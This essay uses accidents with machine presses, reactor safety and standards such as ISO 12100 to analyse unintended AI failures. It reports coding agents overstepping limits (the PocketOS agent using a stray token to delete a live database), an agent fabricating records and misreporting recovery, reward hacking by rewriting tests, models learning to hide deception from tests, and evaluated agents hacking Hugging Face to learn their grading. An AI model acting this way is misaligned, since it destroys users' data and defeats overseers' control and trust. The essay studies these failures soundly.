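# Accidents from ordinary machines as a model for AI failures without deliberate misbehaviour

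## What counts as an accident, a malfunction and misbehaviour

The machine analogy is the claim that unintended failures of artificial intelligence (AI) resemble accidents with ordinary machines, and that people should study and manage them in the same way. Engineers have more than a century of experience with accidental injuries from presses, boilers and aircraft. Parts wear out, guards fail, and sometimes every part works but the combination still hurts someone. The analogy covers only harm that neither people nor the AI system set out to cause, so it excludes criminals who use AI as a weapon and AI systems that scheme against the people in charge of them. How much AI risk it covers depends on the definitions of "accident", "malfunction" and "misbehaviour", which engineers, lawyers and AI researchers use differently.

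### A press and a database

Real accidents are rarely as simple as a switch sticking and a metal-stamping press coming down a second time while the operator's hand is inside clearing scrap. OSHA's *Accident Report Detail*, an entry in the files of the US workplace safety regulator, describes a press tender who raised the safety gate of a 75-ton punch press and reached in one morning in June 1986. His knee hit the right palm button, which had no cover against accidental contact, and the machine tripped. He lost two fingers and part of a third. The micro switch "apparently" malfunctioned, but the entry is only a few lines long, and a reader cannot tell how much the switch and the uncovered button each contributed to the accident.

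The AI case dates from 24 April 2026 and involves PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to handle bookings. Its founder described the incident in a public post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane). A coding agent (an AI model that takes actions with tools over many steps to complete a task) was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. When it encountered mismatched login credentials, it searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send the hosting company, Railway, a command that deleted the storage volume holding the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the next morning rental staff had no record of the customers at their desks. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire,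 deletes company's entire database*, Railway later recovered the data within 30 minutes of the two chief executives making contact.

Both cases contain a hazard, a state of a system that can lead to harm if conditions turn unfavourable. At the press it was an uncovered button next to an open die, and at PocketOS it was a token that could delete everything, stored in a file the agent could read. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the international standard that gives machine designers their basic terms, tells them to assume that a hazard will eventually lead to harm unless someone adds a protective measure.

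A fault is a defect in a part or a design. A failure occurs when the part or system stops doing what it should. A switch with a weak spring may have that fault for months before it sticks and fails. Computer engineers make the same distinction, and Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, call a fault dormant until it produces an error. Railway's software had a dormant fault. Its dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but an older programming interface deleted the same data immediately and permanently.

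An accident is an unplanned event that causes harm nobody intended. The ISO machine standard defines harm too narrowly for AI, because it counts only physical injury and damage to health, not damage to property. By that definition, PocketOS suffered no harm. Most AI agents so far act on files and accounts, so a useful comparison with machines must also count lost data, money and working days as harm.

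"Malfunction" is harder to apply to AI. ISO defines it as a machine's failure to perform an intended function, but excludes items consisting only of software from its concept of failure. It does so because software does not wear out, and a program that gives a wrong answer today would have given it on the first day to the same input. Avižienis and colleagues give a definition that fits computers. A service fails either because it departs from its specification or because the specification never captured what the system was for, so a system can meet its specification and still fail. In the PocketOS case, nothing suggests that the computers running the model made any arithmetic error. The agent malfunctioned only in the sense that it did not do the job its user had bought it for.

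### Four sources of harm

The simplest cause of a malfunction is a broken part. Machine Design's *Inadequate Punch-Press Safety Measures Cost Operator Her Fingers* describes a press whose mechanism should have limited it to one stroke at a time. Bent and misaligned linkages kept the mechanism from releasing, so the press continued cycling.

The design of the same press was also unsafe, even with every linkage straight. Its palm buttons were 15 inches from the closing surfaces, but officials calculated that, at the press's speed, they had to be 115 inches away for the machine to stop before a hand could reach those surfaces. OSHA's *Hazards Associated with the "Unintended (Double) Cycling" of Mechanical Power Presses* (2010) describes a subtler example from the agency's Omaha office. An employer installed a sensor that should have stopped the press whenever a hand was in the way, and followed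 the manufacturer's wiring diagram exactly, but the diagram was wrong. When the press made an unintended second stroke, maintenance staff blamed a timer, replaced it and put the press back to work. Four days after the first unintended stroke, it happened again and a worker lost three fingers. Railway's instant deletion belongs in this category too, because the interface checked the token, accepted the command and ran it, as its designers had specified.

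Human misuse is the third source, but "misuse" has two meanings. Machine designers must plan for what ISO calls "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use the designer did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour, such as reaching into a die without a hand tool. In AI safety, by contrast, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves "misuse" for people who use AI to cause harm. The machine analogy covers carelessness but not deliberate harm, which is no accident. Carelessness is a large part of the record. OSHA's *29 CFR 1910.217(g) Mechanical Power Press Point of Operation Injury Reports* lists 104 injuries for 1999. In 61 of them someone tripped the press by accident with a hand in the die, and in 31 nobody was using the safeguards. Only 11 involved a repeat stroke or a safeguard that malfunctioned. These figures should be treated with caution, because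 a first diagnosis can be wrong, as in the Omaha case, but they are hard to reconcile with the popular view that machine accidents happen because a part breaks.

The PocketOS case involved predictable carelessness. Somebody created a token for managing web domains, gave it power over the whole account and left it in a file. The blame is disputed. Crane says Railway offered no narrower kind of token. Abdelwahab, an engineer at Railway, gives the company's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*: narrower tokens existed, but the steps for creating a token did not make clear which one to pick, and the easiest path gave more access than the job needed.

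The remaining source is misalignment, a system's disposition to act in ways its developers and users did not intend. It resembles each of the other sources but fits none of them. As with a broken part, the system does not do what people want, but there is no part to replace. It is loosely a design fault, Avižienis and colleagues' second route to failure, because the way the developers trained the system produced it. But nobody set out the disposition in a design that could be inspected, as an electrician could inspect the Omaha wiring diagram and find the mistake. Misalignment also resembles misuse, except that the machine breaks the rule. Crane's agent, for example, broke written instructions never to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

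The PocketOS incident combined misalignment with plain error. According to the explanation the agent generated afterwards, it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test copy. That guess was a factual mistake. But the agent also took a credential from an unrelated file and used it for an irreversible step that nobody had requested, which would have been just as objectionable if the guess had been right. In that case, nothing would have been lost and probably nobody would have noticed. One incident is evidence of a disposition but cannot establish one, because a disposition is a matter of what a system does over many trials.

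### What "deliberate" means for an AI

Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have intentions in the sense that people do. An accident investigator can leave that question open and look at how the system behaves. In the sense used here, an AI system causes harm deliberately if its behaviour steers towards the harm, or towards deceiving the people in charge of it, either as a goal or as a means to one. The test is whether the system would still have acted as it did if the action had not led to the harm or deception. A system that steers towards harm would drop an action that no longer produced it, and would look for another route if somebody blocked the first. A system can meet this definition without having feelings or ill will.

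The test distinguishes choosing an act from intending its result. A driver who deliberately turns and hits a cyclist he never saw chose the turn but not the collision. If he didn't bother to look, he was reckless, but the collision still counts as an accident. The PocketOS deletion counts as one too. Losing the live data did nothing to fix a credential mismatch, and as far as anyone can tell, the agent would have sent the same command if the volume had held only test data.

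Other cases fall on either side of it. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that a coding agent was clearing out an old test folder when it followed 614 links that looked like folders into its user's working files and deleted about 48,000 files. The story rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. If the story is accurate, the failure is close to an ordinary software defect, because the user had asked for a fresh test folder and a clean-up script written by a person could have gone wrong in the same way.

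The case of Replit's coding agent is much harder to classify. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, relays a Fortune report that the agent deleted 1,206 records despite limits its user had typed in capitals, then generated about four thousand fake ones and told him, wrongly, that the originals couldn't be recovered. Huang writes that the fake records were meant to cover the damage. If so, the agent deleted the records by accident and then deliberately deceived its user. But an agent might also fill an empty table because the application needs entries to run, and be mistaken about recovery. To tell the two apart, someone would have to rerun the situation and see whether the agent still fabricates records when it has nothing to hide.

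Asking the agent why it issued the command yields only weak evidence. Crane calls his agent's explanation a confession, but the model generated it after the event, in answer to a question from an angry customer, by the same process that generates all its text. The explanation may still list the rules correctly, and Crane says the list matches Cursor's documentation.

### How training produces an agent

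A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, software gives the model a passage of text, has it predict the next word or word fragment, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. After training on trillions of words, the model can continue almost any text, including computer code and replies to instructions.

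Developers then turn this predictor into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and applying reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that checks whether code passes its tests. For an agent, each attempt is a long series of steps in which the model writes a command and the surrounding software runs it and returns the result as text. A single score at the end may have to cover hundreds of these steps.

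A score only approximates what developers want, and reward hacking is scoring well by a route they did not intend. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) mentions a boat in a video game that learned to set itself on fire to earn points, and a robot that learned to trick its human monitor into thinking it had succeeded. "Trick" probably overstates the second case, because training reinforces whatever movements earn approval, and a controller can learn a misleading posture without any representation of the person watching. A coding agent can do the equivalent by rewriting a failing test so that it passes, instead of repairing the program. If the grade depends only on the test result, both routes earn full marks and training reinforces both. A system can therefore come to pursue an unintended result without malice or a plan to deceive, but a capable model that also hides the altered test from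 its user is deliberately deceiving them.

Arnold and Toner compare such systems to a genie that grants exactly what its owner asked for. The comparison fits training, where only the score counts, better than it fits the PocketOS agent. None of the agent's instructions mentioned deletion, so it was not taking one too literally.

Engineers write the training software, choose the texts and tasks, and build the graders, but no programmer wrote a line telling the agent what to do when credentials do not match. The model's behaviour in a given situation depends on all its weights together. Even the written rules that accompany a task reach the model as more text, so they make some actions less likely but rule none out. Crane calls them "advisory, not enforcing".

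The repairs show the difference most clearly. In Omaha, the manufacturer's electrician rewired the sensor and corrected the diagram. Railway changed its interface so that every deletion now waits 48 hours. Both could fix the defect directly. A developer who wants to remove an agent's tendency to use stray credentials can't do that, and must train the model further and then test whether the tendency has gone.

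### The question and five answers

There are five views on how well accidents with ordinary machines model harm that nobody, including the AI system, set out to cause. The first is that they are a very good model, and that the usual routine of finding hazards, estimating risks and adding safeguards works for AI as it does for an industrial press. The second draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which holds that some systems are so complex and have so little slack that accidents are inevitable in the long run, and adds that AI is becoming part of such systems. The third is system safety, an approach associated with the engineer Nancy Leveson, which keeps the comparison but treats accidents as failures to enforce limits on what a system does, rather than mainly as the result of broken parts. The fourth relies on measurements of AI models, which suggest that their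 errors on hard tasks may vary between attempts more than they reflect any consistent wrong aim, and this would make their failures more like industrial accidents than deliberate schemes. The fifth is that the analogy fails because a system that learns its behaviour lacks the known design and stable parts on which machine safety engineering depends.

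## The view that ordinary safety engineering covers AI

The case for managing AI like any other machine starts from how dangerous machines used to be. *Improvements in Workplace Safety*, a 1999 history from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that about 23,000 Americans died in industrial accidents in 1913, or 61 per 100,000 workers. By 1997 the rate of fatal workplace accidents was about 4 per 100,000. Engineering explains only part of the decline, because millions of people had moved from factories and farms into offices, and hospitals had become better at saving the injured. But the rate also fell within dangerous trades such as mining, where annual deaths per 100,000 miners dropped from 329 in 1911 to 1915 to 25 in 1996 and 1997.

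Springs still break and switches still stick. Engineers made machines safer by assuming that parts would fail and that operators would be tired or careless, and by designing the machines so that a single failure or mistake rarely hurt anybody. On this view, an AI model is one more unreliable part, and engineers already know how to build safe systems out of unreliable parts.

### From hazards to safeguards

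The routine for machines comes from ISO 12100, the designers' standard that supplied the earlier definition of malfunction. The European Union's new machine safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), makes nearly the same routine a legal duty. A designer first sets the machine's limits, meaning what it is for and how people are likely to misuse it. The designer then lists the hazards over the machine's whole life, including cleaning, repair and scrapping. For a press, the list includes the closing die, a flywheel that keeps turning after someone cuts the power, and a heavy die that can fall while a fitter is changing it. The list matters more than any later calculation because designers don't build safeguards against hazards they haven't identified.

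For each hazard, the designer estimates a risk, which combines how likely an injury is with how bad it would be. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains how the oil industry does this. MIRI is an American organisation that wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI. Engineers often round probabilities to the nearest factor of ten, sort injuries into a few classes from first aid to death, and plot each hazard on a grid called a risk matrix. The probabilities cover a fixed period, usually a year.

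Very roughly, the largest risk the industry routinely accepts from a single source is a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death a year, which is about the average American's chance of dying in a car crash. NASA accepts up to a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission. People have to decide how much danger the work is worth, so a risk matrix can't be used to choose the right threshold.

When a risk is too high, ISO 12100 sets out three kinds of remedy in a fixed order. The designer first tries to remove the hazard by changing the design. If some hazard remains, the designer adds a guard or a protective device, and uses warning signs, instructions and training only after that. For a press, the best remedy is a feed mechanism that keeps hands out, or a stroke so short that a finger doesn't fit. (The EU's list of higher-risk machines leaves out presses whose moving parts travel 6 millimetres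 or less.) A light curtain, which stops the press when a hand breaks a beam, comes second. A sign telling the operator to keep clear comes last, because it works only if the operator reads it, remembers it and obeys it every time.

In the PocketOS accident, the written rules against destructive commands were a warning sign addressed to a language model. A token that could only manage web domains would have removed the hazard, and the 48-hour delay that Railway later added to its interface is a guard. Neither remedy requires anyone to understand why the model went looking for a credential. The view is attractive mainly because it lets an engineer make the surroundings of an AI system safer without first solving the hard problem of making the system itself trustworthy.

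To decide which safeguards a machine needs, engineers also have to know how its parts can fail. In failure modes and effects analysis, which the US military introduced in the late 1940s, an engineer lists every way each part could fail, what the machine would then do, and how anyone would notice. Many companies score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. A palm-button switch that sticks closed might score 9, 3 and 7, which makes 189, while a slow oil leak might score 3, 6 and 2, which makes 36. These products are useful only for deciding what to look at first. They don't show that the switch is five times as dangerous as the leak, because the scores are rankings rather than measurements.

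The score for detection reflects the distinction reliability engineers make between hidden and evident failures. In the MIRI essay's example, a flat tyre is evident, but a flat spare stays hidden until the driver needs it. Safeguards are especially prone to hidden failures because they rarely have to act. If a light curtain fails, the press may keep stamping parts as usual, and the first sign of trouble may be an injury. Engineers therefore test safeguards on a schedule, or build circuits that check the curtain at every stroke and stop the press if the check fails.

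### Two guards on one press

A fault tree works in the other direction, down from the accident. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes the accident at the top, such as "the die closes on a hand", and the events that could cause it underneath. An OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins them when all must happen together. If the events are rare, their probabilities roughly add at an OR gate. Probabilities multiply at an AND gate if the events are independent, meaning that one guard's failure doesn't make the other's more likely.

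Suppose that a hand enters a press 10 times a year while the die could close, and that two guards protect it, say a light curtain and a barrier that locks the drive. Each guard fails once in every 1,000 demands. An injury requires a hand in the press and a failure of both guards, so the expected rate is

10 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵ injuries a year.

The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the die always closes when both guards fail. A press with both guards would injure somebody about once in 100,000 years, so a company with 1,000 of them would expect one injury a century. With a single guard, each press would cause 10⁻² injuries a year, and the same company would expect 10 injuries a year. The second guard is no better made than the first, yet it cuts injuries by a factor of 1,000. To get the same result from one guard, an engineer would have to build a device that failed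 only once in a million demands and prove that it was that reliable.

This gain shrinks to the extent that a single cause, such as the failure of a shared power supply, can disable both guards. The tree also needs a branch for days when nobody uses the guards. Nearly a third of the press injuries in OSHA's list happened on such days, and a calculation of the guards' reliability would miss them.

Designers should prefer removing a hazard to guarding it because the injury rate depends directly on the first number in the sum, how many times a year a hand enters the machine. If an automatic feed reduces the entries from 10 a year to one, the injury rate falls by a factor of ten, even if the guards are a hundred times worse than the engineer believed. If no hand ever enters, the quality of the guards doesn't matter.

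The same tree also works for a coding agent. If an agent tries to delete live data 10 times a year, a permission check stops all but one attempt in 1,000, and backups fail to restore the data once in 1,000 deletions, the expected rate of permanent loss is again 10⁻⁵ a year. The arithmetic is the same whether the demand on the safeguards comes from an operator's knee, a sticking switch or a language model. Believers in ordinary safety engineering can therefore accept nearly everything critics say about how unreliable AI models are. They need only a rough upper limit on how often the model does something dangerous, and safeguards that don't depend on the model. Critics reply that the limit is unknown and may change with every new model or task.

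### Grading the safeguards

A figure such as one failure in 1,000 demands needs to be justified. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sets four grades for safeguards, called safety integrity levels. A safeguard here could be a light curtain together with the circuit that stops the press. The standard measures a rarely needed safeguard by how often it fails when needed, and one needed more often by its dangerous failures per hour. The press guards, with ten demands a year, would fall into the second group.

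| Safety integrity level | Needed at most once a year: failures per demand | Needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers choose the level by working back from the risk they will accept. If an unguarded press would cause 10 injuries a year and its owner will tolerate one in 1,000 years, the safeguards together must cut the rate by a factor of 10,000. The engineer can split that reduction between two moderately reliable devices or get it all from one very reliable device.

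For relays and sensors, failure rates come from tests and from records of parts in service. Software, which does not wear out, has no such record. IEC 61508 instead prescribes how people should write, review and test the program, with stricter methods for the higher levels. This relies on the reasonable assumption that careful work leaves fewer mistakes, but a list of completed reviews does not give a failure rate. So even before AI, the levels depended partly on trust in the development process.

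AI fits badly into that process. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at level 2 and above. *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from ISO and IEC, is less restrictive. It sorts AI technologies into those that engineers can develop under existing safety standards, those that need additional methods, and those for which no known methods are good enough.

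Engineers usually avoid the difficulty by keeping AI out of the safety function. A learned program may plan the path of a robot arm, while a fence and a simple switch on its gate protect the people nearby. The planner then needs no integrity level, provided the switch has a high one. This works when a simple device can detect the danger, such as a moving arm, an overheating tank or a command to delete a storage volume. It works much less well when the danger is in the content of the AI's output. For example, no simple device can detect a plausible but wrong recommendation about a drug dose.

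### Harm when nothing malfunctions

Some AI systems are themselves safeguards. The European Trade Union Confederation describes an imaginary case in Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. A forklift truck uses AI to detect an imminent collision and apply the brake. When a colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system does not recognise a person, even though every sensor and circuit may be working. The brake never engages, and the driver has to stop the truck.

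Car makers met this problem early and responded with ISO 21448 (2022), a road vehicle standard for the "safety of the intended functionality". It addresses harm that arises even though no part has malfunctioned, either because the function is not good enough for the situation or because a driver misuses it in a predictable way. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, an unusual coat or a pedestrian half hidden by boxes, that turn a limitation of the system into dangerous behaviour.

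The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. For a known hazardous situation, engineers can improve the sensor, restrict where the system operates or hand control to the driver. Unknown hazardous situations are harder to deal with. Engineers search for them with simulations, test drives and reports from vehicles in use, and must then argue that those they haven't found, and so can't inspect, are acceptably rare.

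ISO 21448 extends machine safety by dropping the assumption that an accident needs a faulty component. But much still depends on engineers finding the problem, as an example from medicine shows. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recount in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The model used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, the treatment for sepsis, so it had learned to predict sepsis partly from signs that doctors had already recognised it. An engineer following ISO 21448 could have classed this failure as a "known limitation of the function", but only after someone had noticed that the model was using antibiotic prescriptions.

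Designers begin the routine by fixing the limits of the machine, which is harder for a general-purpose assistant than for a press that only stamps metal. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, define an advanced assistant as an agent that plans and carries out sequences of actions for its user across one or more domains. They expect the potential for accidents from misspecified or misinterpreted instructions to grow with the assistant's autonomy. They also find that existing evaluations focus on the model and tend to neglect the people and organisations around it. A machine designer would consider such an evaluation incomplete, since a press injures people only when someone is operating it. The remedy is to assess the risks of each use of the assistant separately, which is feasible for a hospital or a bank but hardly for a company selling one model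 to customers worldwide.

### The European machine law

The EU has begun to write these ideas into law. The Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Annex III requires manufacturers to determine a machine's limits, identify its hazards, estimate the risks and reduce them. For machines with "self-evolving behaviour", the risk assessment must also include hazards that the manufacturer could foresee, at the time of sale, from the way the behaviour is meant to evolve.

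The rules for control systems are more concrete. A self-evolving control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Safety software must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure that the data remain available for a year. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. These are familiar kinds of safeguards, because they set fixed limits on a part whose behaviour may vary.

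The regulation also treats learned safeguards more strictly than presses. Safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour are one of six categories that require outside assessment, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*. The maker of a hand-loaded metal press may assess its own product if it follows the relevant European standards. One ground the regulation gives for putting a category on the stricter list is "a degree of uncertainty" in existing risk assessment methods for new technologies. European lawmakers thus brought AI into machine safety while acknowledging that the field's methods may not be ready for it.

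The regulation never defines "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear how much AI the stricter rules cover. The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the term could mean only systems that keep learning after sale, or also models whose parameters change during training and then stay fixed. Most machine-learning models in use are fixed in this way. On the narrow reading, the forklift's brake would not need outside assessment if its developers froze the model before selling it, even though freezing a model does not make its vision more accurate.

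In July 2026 the European Union changed the arrangement again with a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) concludes that the regulation will be the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

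Trade unionists object in Social Europe that this leaves workers without AI-specific safeguards for two years. They are right that nobody yet knows what the transferred rules will contain. But the same package postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in regulated products to August 2028, so leaving machinery under the Act would not have brought those rules into force any sooner.

The law's scope matters more to the machine analogy than its timetable. The regulation defines machinery mainly as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves. That includes a robot arm with a learned controller but not Crane's coding agent, which harmed data. Lawmakers have extended machine safety rules to AI inside machines, which is a much smaller step than treating AI in general as a machine.

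### Estimating risk for AI models

Probabilistic risk assessment comes closer to covering AI models that have no moving parts. It combines fault trees with event trees, which trace an initial failure forward through the success or failure of each safeguard. Nuclear engineers combined the two in the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and the space and chemical industries now use similar methods. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for AI models. Assessors systematically examine the aspects of a system that could create danger, such as its capabilities, knowledge and access. They trace paths from each aspect to harm in society, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and record the reasoning behind every estimate.

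The method organises what people know about a model, and writing the reasoning down lets a second assessor challenge a particular step instead of the overall conclusion. But the method can't make up for missing knowledge. A maker of light curtains for presses can count failures over years of service, while an assessor of a new model often has to reason from scenarios and expert judgement. A probability obtained that way may be off by a factor of a hundred without anyone noticing.

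The former ExxonMobil engineer who wrote the MIRI essay reaches a similar but harsher judgement, that traditional risk assessment mostly fails for the long-term effects of AI smarter than people. A refinery's risk assessors usually have years or decades of data and detailed causal models of the process, the engineer writes, while AI companies have benchmarks. Some of the concepts still apply, and the most useful for existing AI systems is the distinction between hidden and evident failures.

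AI developers sometimes place a model in a staged situation where deception would help it succeed, and watch what it does. If the model deceives, they can see the failure and learn from it. A newcomer might then train the model to pass such tests. This could make the model honest, but it could also make it better at recognising tests or concealing what it does. The essay calls this a force that turns evident failures into hidden ones. No maintenance procedure in a refinery makes a stuck valve look closed during inspections. A model that deliberately conceals its conduct is no longer a case of accidental failure, but training can also hide information about accidents. If it suppresses the visible signs of a careless habit but not the habit itself, engineers lose the near misses they would have learned from.

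The essay also places AI on a risk matrix, with human extinction as the worst credible outcome. For the probability, it uses the median answer of AI experts in a 2023 survey, which was 5 or 10 per cent depending on the wording of the question. It compares this with the limit set by the physicist Arthur Compton, who resolved to leave the Manhattan Project if the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere exceeded 3 in a million. Five per cent is about four orders of magnitude higher, and a risk that high would have meant an immediate halt in the engineer's old job.

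This comparison is the essay's weakest evidence about accidents. The survey collected opinions, not failure rates, and the author concedes that the figure is for a whole field rather than for one project in one year. Much of the argument concerns a hostile superintelligence, whose harm would be deliberate rather than accidental. The question about residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards, is better founded. Refinery managers routinely see an estimate of the risk before and after each proposed measure, but the engineer knows of no leading AI company that has published anything like a concrete estimate of the residual risk from its work.

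According to the reliability engineer's review, companies in a mature industry do not begin an operation unless they can establish its safety with the required confidence. Applied strictly to AI, this practice might require a developer to leave some systems switched off until it could estimate what they would do. People who say that ordinary safety engineering covers AI usually mean that AI is manageable, and this implication should trouble anyone who finds the machine analogy comforting.

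### Who has to prevent the accidents

Safety methods prevent accidents only when somebody pays to use them. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor offer the best-developed argument that somebody will. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025) treats AI as a tool that, like electricity or the internet, can transform an economy over decades while remaining under human control. They hold that the companies that develop and deploy AI are primarily responsible for preventing accidents, as with other technologies. They argue that market forces will often give these companies enough reason to be careful, and that safety regulation should fill the gaps.

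Many of the techniques that proponents of this view recommend come from engineering and computer security. A fail-safe puts a system into a harmless state when it malfunctions. A circuit breaker halts operations when some measure crosses a limit. The principle of least privilege gives a program only the access its task requires. Designers also make actions reversible where they can. PocketOS had neither least privilege nor reversibility when it lost its database, though both ideas were decades old.

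Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that firms in some industries once competed by neglecting safety, including American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and garment factories. Those firms could leave the costs of accidents to workers and customers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this kind of competition ended once regulation made the firms bear the costs. Their modern example is self-driving cars, where they think safety helped to determine which companies succeeded. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the industry, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. These three companies and Tesla, the fourth in the example, are a small sample to generalise from, but the loss of a licence is at least one clear way that poor safety can damage a business.

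Narayanan and Kapoor also describe exceptions to this pattern. After a crash, investigators can usually trace the harm to a product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still dispute what harm social media recommendation systems have done, and neither markets nor regulators have done much to discipline the companies. Another exception is a company so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation, such as one whose agent controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on all of them. They regard that as mainly a problem of concentrated power.

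Their optimism about accidents applies to fewer cases than it first appears to, because they treat misalignment as a separate category. Misalignment covers systems that work as designed or commanded when the design or command failed to capture what people wanted. By that definition, much unintended AI harm, including harm from reward hacking, is not an accident. For misalignment, they rely on defences outside the model and on organisations giving a system important tasks only after it has performed well in minor ones. However, the PocketOS agent reached important data while doing a minor task.

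In September 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. In the preceding months, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported several cases of agents escaping their developers' control. In the most prominent case, hundreds of OpenAI agents under evaluation got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation graded them. Narayanan and Kapoor still hold that AI is a normal technology and that these cases are mainly security failures, which precautions known at the time would have prevented. But they concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

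The concession is consistent with the engineering argument. If known precautions would have stopped the agents, the Hugging Face incident was a failure to fit guards, like many accidents with presses. But the concession does weaken the claim that market forces will often provide an adequate incentive. OpenAI had money, expertise and a reputation to lose, yet in the authors' judgement it did not protect itself adequately. In the industries they themselves list, safety improved after regulators compelled it.

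They also admit that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models, before widespread deployment. Machine law has a similar gap. The Machinery Regulation sets conditions for putting a product on the market or into service, and exempts machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. The exemption is understandable, because an experimental press endangers only the few people in the room. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also still being tested, but they harmed a company outside the laboratory.

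## The view that complex systems make accidents inevitable

The calculated injury rate for the press with two guards was so low because it assumed a complete list of the ways a hand could get hurt. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that for some systems nobody can write such a list. In these systems, he argued, small failures will sooner or later combine in ways no designer foresaw, defeat the safeguards and confuse the people in charge. He called this a normal accident. *Book Review*, a course summary of his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, quotes his comparison with death, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." An accident is normal in this sense if it follows from the structure of the system, even if it happens very rarely.

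The theory grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow recalls in The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents* that he had to write a position paper on it in 1979. His work on organisations had been moving towards an analysis of power, but he quickly decided that the accident had a different explanation.

### Three Mile Island

The plant's second reactor used two loops of water. The primary loop, under high pressure, carried heat from the radioactive core to steam generators, where the heat boiled water in the secondary loop to make steam that drove a turbine. Early on 28 March 1979, a crew was clearing a clogged pipe in the equipment that purifies the secondary water. A faulty valve had let water leak into the air lines that controlled this equipment, which probably made the equipment's valves snap shut. The same leak had occurred at least twice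 before. At 36 seconds past 4 a.m., the pumps that fed the steam generators began to stop.

At first the automatic systems worked as designed. The turbine shut down within two seconds. The primary water expanded because it could no longer get rid of its heat, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure. Eight seconds into the accident, control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. But a reactor core still gives off heat after that, initially about 6 per cent as much as before, and it melts if nothing cools it.

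Backup pumps for the steam generators started automatically. An operator saw that they were running, but a closed valve on each of the two backup lines blocked the water. Workers had closed both valves for a test two days earlier and may never have reopened them. Two lights on the control panel showed that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The crew found the closed valves after eight minutes. The delay did little direct damage, but it distracted the crew from a much worse problem.

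The relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light on the panel seemed to confirm that it had closed, but the light showed only that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off. In the first 100 minutes, the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons of water, more than a third of what the system held, through this valve and a drain line.

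No instrument showed how much water covered the core. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the vessel was always full in normal operation, so none was needed. The operators instead watched the water level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that normally holds some steam as a cushion. A high level there usually meant that the core had plenty of water. But once the pressure fell far enough, water in the core began to boil, and the steam pushed the remaining water up into the pressurizer. The level there rose because the core was losing water, and the gauge showed the rise accurately.

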